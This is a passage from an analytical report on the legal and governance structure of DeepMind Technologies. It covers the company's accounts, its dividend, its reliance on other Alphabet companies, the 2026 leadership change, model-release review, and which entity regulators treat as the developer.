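The auditor, Ernst & Young, treated those charges as a fraud risk because managers might override the controls on them. It reviewed the company's policy on prices within the group and tested the calculations behind the recharges. It concluded that the accounts for both years gave a true and fair view.

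The accounts for 2025 were due by 30 September 2026, according to CompTrack, so newer figures may already be on the register. They will show whether the higher margin of 2024 lasted. The accounts for 2026, the first to cover the period after Hassabis changed roles, are due in September 2027.

### Staff and equipment

According to DeepMind Technologies' section 172 statements for 2023 and 2024, the "Company's workforce is directly employed by other Alphabet group companies". The arrangement therefore began in 2023 at the latest. The accounts still refer to commuting and business travel by "the Company's employees" in a note on carbon emissions, but this is probably standard wording from elsewhere in the group.

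The company also owns little equipment. At the end of 2024 its only tangible assets were furniture and fixtures with a book value of £176,000. It reported using 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year, and the sources it lists are electricity and heating for leased offices. Its emissions report covers only operations it controls, which suggests that other Alphabet companies run the data centres where its research takes place.

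DeepMind Technologies therefore sells more than £1 billion of research a year using other companies' staff and, most likely, other companies' computers. The directors list this dependence among the principal risks, because the company would be less able to develop advanced AI if the rest of the group failed to attract and keep talented people. Its board can decide what the company agrees to buy and sell, but only the researchers' employers have the legal power to hire them, dismiss them and set their pay.

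### The dividend and Google's promise of support

In 2023 the company paid a £175 million dividend to its parent, DeepMind Holdings. The dividend was almost equal to the company's combined profits for 2022 and 2023, £173.8 million, and similar to the margin that other Alphabet companies had paid it on its research.

The dividend also needed a formal decision from the directors, Yi and Bohan, which they could not simply leave to the laboratory's managers. Under the usual rules for a British company, the directors either pay a dividend themselves or recommend one for the shareholders to approve.

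Google LLC's written promise of support is meant to ensure that the company can pay its creditors. In the 2024 accounts, the promise covers at least twelve months from 23 July 2025, the day the board approved the accounts. The directors rely on it when they state that the company can continue in business.

The company is profitable and has net assets of £556 million, but its directors still have good reason to ask for this promise because it relies on the group for its income, its staff and access to its money. At the end of 2024, other group companies owed it £459 million, about two-thirds of its total assets. Some of this was money in a cash pool, where group companies put their spare cash in one place. Letters of this kind often give outside creditors no right to sue the parent, and the accounts do not reproduce the wording of this one.

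### What the directors say about their own role

According to DeepMind's section 172 statement for 2024, the board leaves day-to-day decisions to managers. Unusually, these managers give information about business relationships, research collaborations and compliance to "the Alphabet board", and "that information is shared with the Company's directors".

Managers ordinarily report to the board that delegated the work to them, and that board reports to the parent. Here the information goes to the top of the group first. The managers probably work for another Alphabet company, since the whole workforce does. This account describes Yi and Bohan receiving information about the laboratory, but doesn't describe anything they did in response.

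The directors made at least some decisions, since they approved the accounts and must have had a part in the dividend. The statement does not give the timing of the reports, so the directors may have received some of them early enough to object. They may also have received other information directly. The auditor reviewed board minutes for 2023 and 2024, so the board kept a record of its business.

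However, the statement is weak evidence of active oversight. It gives no example of a decision in which the directors weighed one interest against another. Elsewhere in the accounts, the directors say they considered suppliers and customers in the company's "principal decisions", and refer to the review of the business. That review covers the merger, turnover, expenses and assets, but does not identify any decision by the board. The section 172 statement for 2023 does not mention even the £175 million dividend.

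The statements for 2023 and 2024 are also nearly identical apart from dates and a page reference, although the merger took place in 2023. Large companies often reuse such wording, so the repetition does not show that the directors were careless, but it makes the statements less useful for finding out what they considered.

Only one sentence covers employees, the one about other Alphabet companies employing the workforce. The Act requires directors to consider the interests of "the company's employees", but DeepMind Technologies apparently has none, so that specific duty has little to apply to. The researchers' interests could still matter to the board because the business depends on their work.

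The statement includes a mission, "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", but putting it in an annual report does not make it one of the company's legal purposes.

### The leadership change of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu, until then the division's chief technology officer, took over as its senior vice president. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains the messages that Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, sent to staff. Pichai wrote that Kavukcuoglu would report to him and oversee the development of Gemini, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams.

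Hassabis would advise the division and work with Pichai on strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work. He would also continue to lead Isomorphic Labs. He described the change as his own decision, saying that AGI was close and he wanted time to influence how it arrived.

*Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, at the time of the leadership change, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its original June launch date and Google had lost senior researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced his departure the same day as the change. These problems may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone does not prove it.

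The transfer of power was probably more gradual than the change of titles. Peers writes in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day. Hassabis's message partly supports this, since he wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and other leaders "for a while".

Kavukcuoglu had also reported directly to Pichai since June 2025, when he became Google's chief AI architect and a senior vice president, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). As chief technology officer, he still reported to Hassabis. He was due to move from London to California. The August change removed Hassabis from that chain of command, so the division's head reported only to Google's chief executive.

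### Why the chair of a division is not a director

A company's directors normally choose one of themselves to chair the board and run its meetings. Alphabet has such a chair, John Hennessy, who signed a letter to shareholders in its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Google DeepMind is a division and has no board of directors, so Alphabet decides the duties and powers of its "chair". Hassabis describes the role as strategic and advisory.

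"Chief Scientist of Alphabet" is likewise an executive title, and does not give Hassabis a seat on Alphabet's board. He would need a separate appointment to rejoin the board of DeepMind Technologies, and the messages of 5 August do not mention one.

Kavukcuoglu's roles at Google also do not make him a director of the British company. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) called him the division's "chief" on 30 November, but his formal title, on Google's *Featured authors* page, is senior vice president of Google DeepMind and chief AI architect of Google. Alphabet could change who led the laboratory, and whom that person reported to, without filing anything at Companies House.

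### Who approves the release of a model

The division and its owner also decide on model releases. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026) on responsible AI. Other reviews cover the applications that use the models. A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, makes recommendations on the long-term risks and benefits of AGI. Google does not describe the council as having a veto over releases.

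Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out extra steps for models that could cause severe harm, for example by helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, was still the latest on Google DeepMind's list of versions in late July. The main steps are as follows:

1. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, staff test whether it has reached certain thresholds of dangerous capability.
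2. If it has, they develop safeguards and assess the risk that remains. For the more dangerous thresholds they must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.
3. An "appropriate governance function" decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The model's release normally has to wait for this decision.

For models that could speed up AI research or escape human control, the third step also applies to some high-risk uses inside Google.

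The framework's one-paragraph section on governance does not identify the "appropriate governance function". It says that the organisation has clearly allocated responsibility and has legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating problems. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section "thin" and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment. The Launch Review forum approves releases, so it probably accepts the risk in most cases, but a more senior group may decide the hardest ones. Google's description of the forum does not list its members, its voting rules or anyone who can overrule it.

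Neither Google's description of its review bodies nor the framework's governance section gives the directors of DeepMind Technologies a role. They may have no formal decision to make, because the company supplies research and other Alphabet companies release the products. The Alphabet board members on the AGI Futures Council appear more involved in these matters than Yi and Bohan are.

### Which company answers to regulators

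Safety laws apply to legal persons, so a regulator has to identify a company behind the name "Google DeepMind". California's SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of the obligations fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Any Alphabet company that trained such a model would therefore meet the revenue test, however small its own revenue. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires developers above the revenue threshold to publish a safety framework and put it into practice.

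It is not clear which company Google treats as the developer. DeepMind Technologies could qualify if training a model was part of the research it sold. Google LLC seems more likely, because DeepMind Technologies has no workforce of its own and almost no equipment, and the models carry Google's name. More than one company might meet the definition, since teams in several countries work on Gemini.

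The European Union's AI Act uses a different test, which DeepMind Technologies is less likely to meet. The "provider" of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. A Google company that pays for research and sells the resulting model as Gemini fits that description, even if a subsidiary did the work. Google has signed the EU's code of practice for such models, but "Google" is also a brand, so the signature does not establish which legal entity is the provider.

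Governments can deal with the division when they do not need a binding contract. Hassabis signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which covers AI opportunities and security, as chief executive of Google DeepMind. A memorandum of understanding records intentions and is not usually enforceable in court, so he did not need to be a director of DeepMind Technologies to sign it. A binding agreement would have needed a legal entity as a party, such as DeepMind Technologies or Google LLC, and a signatory with authority to act for it.
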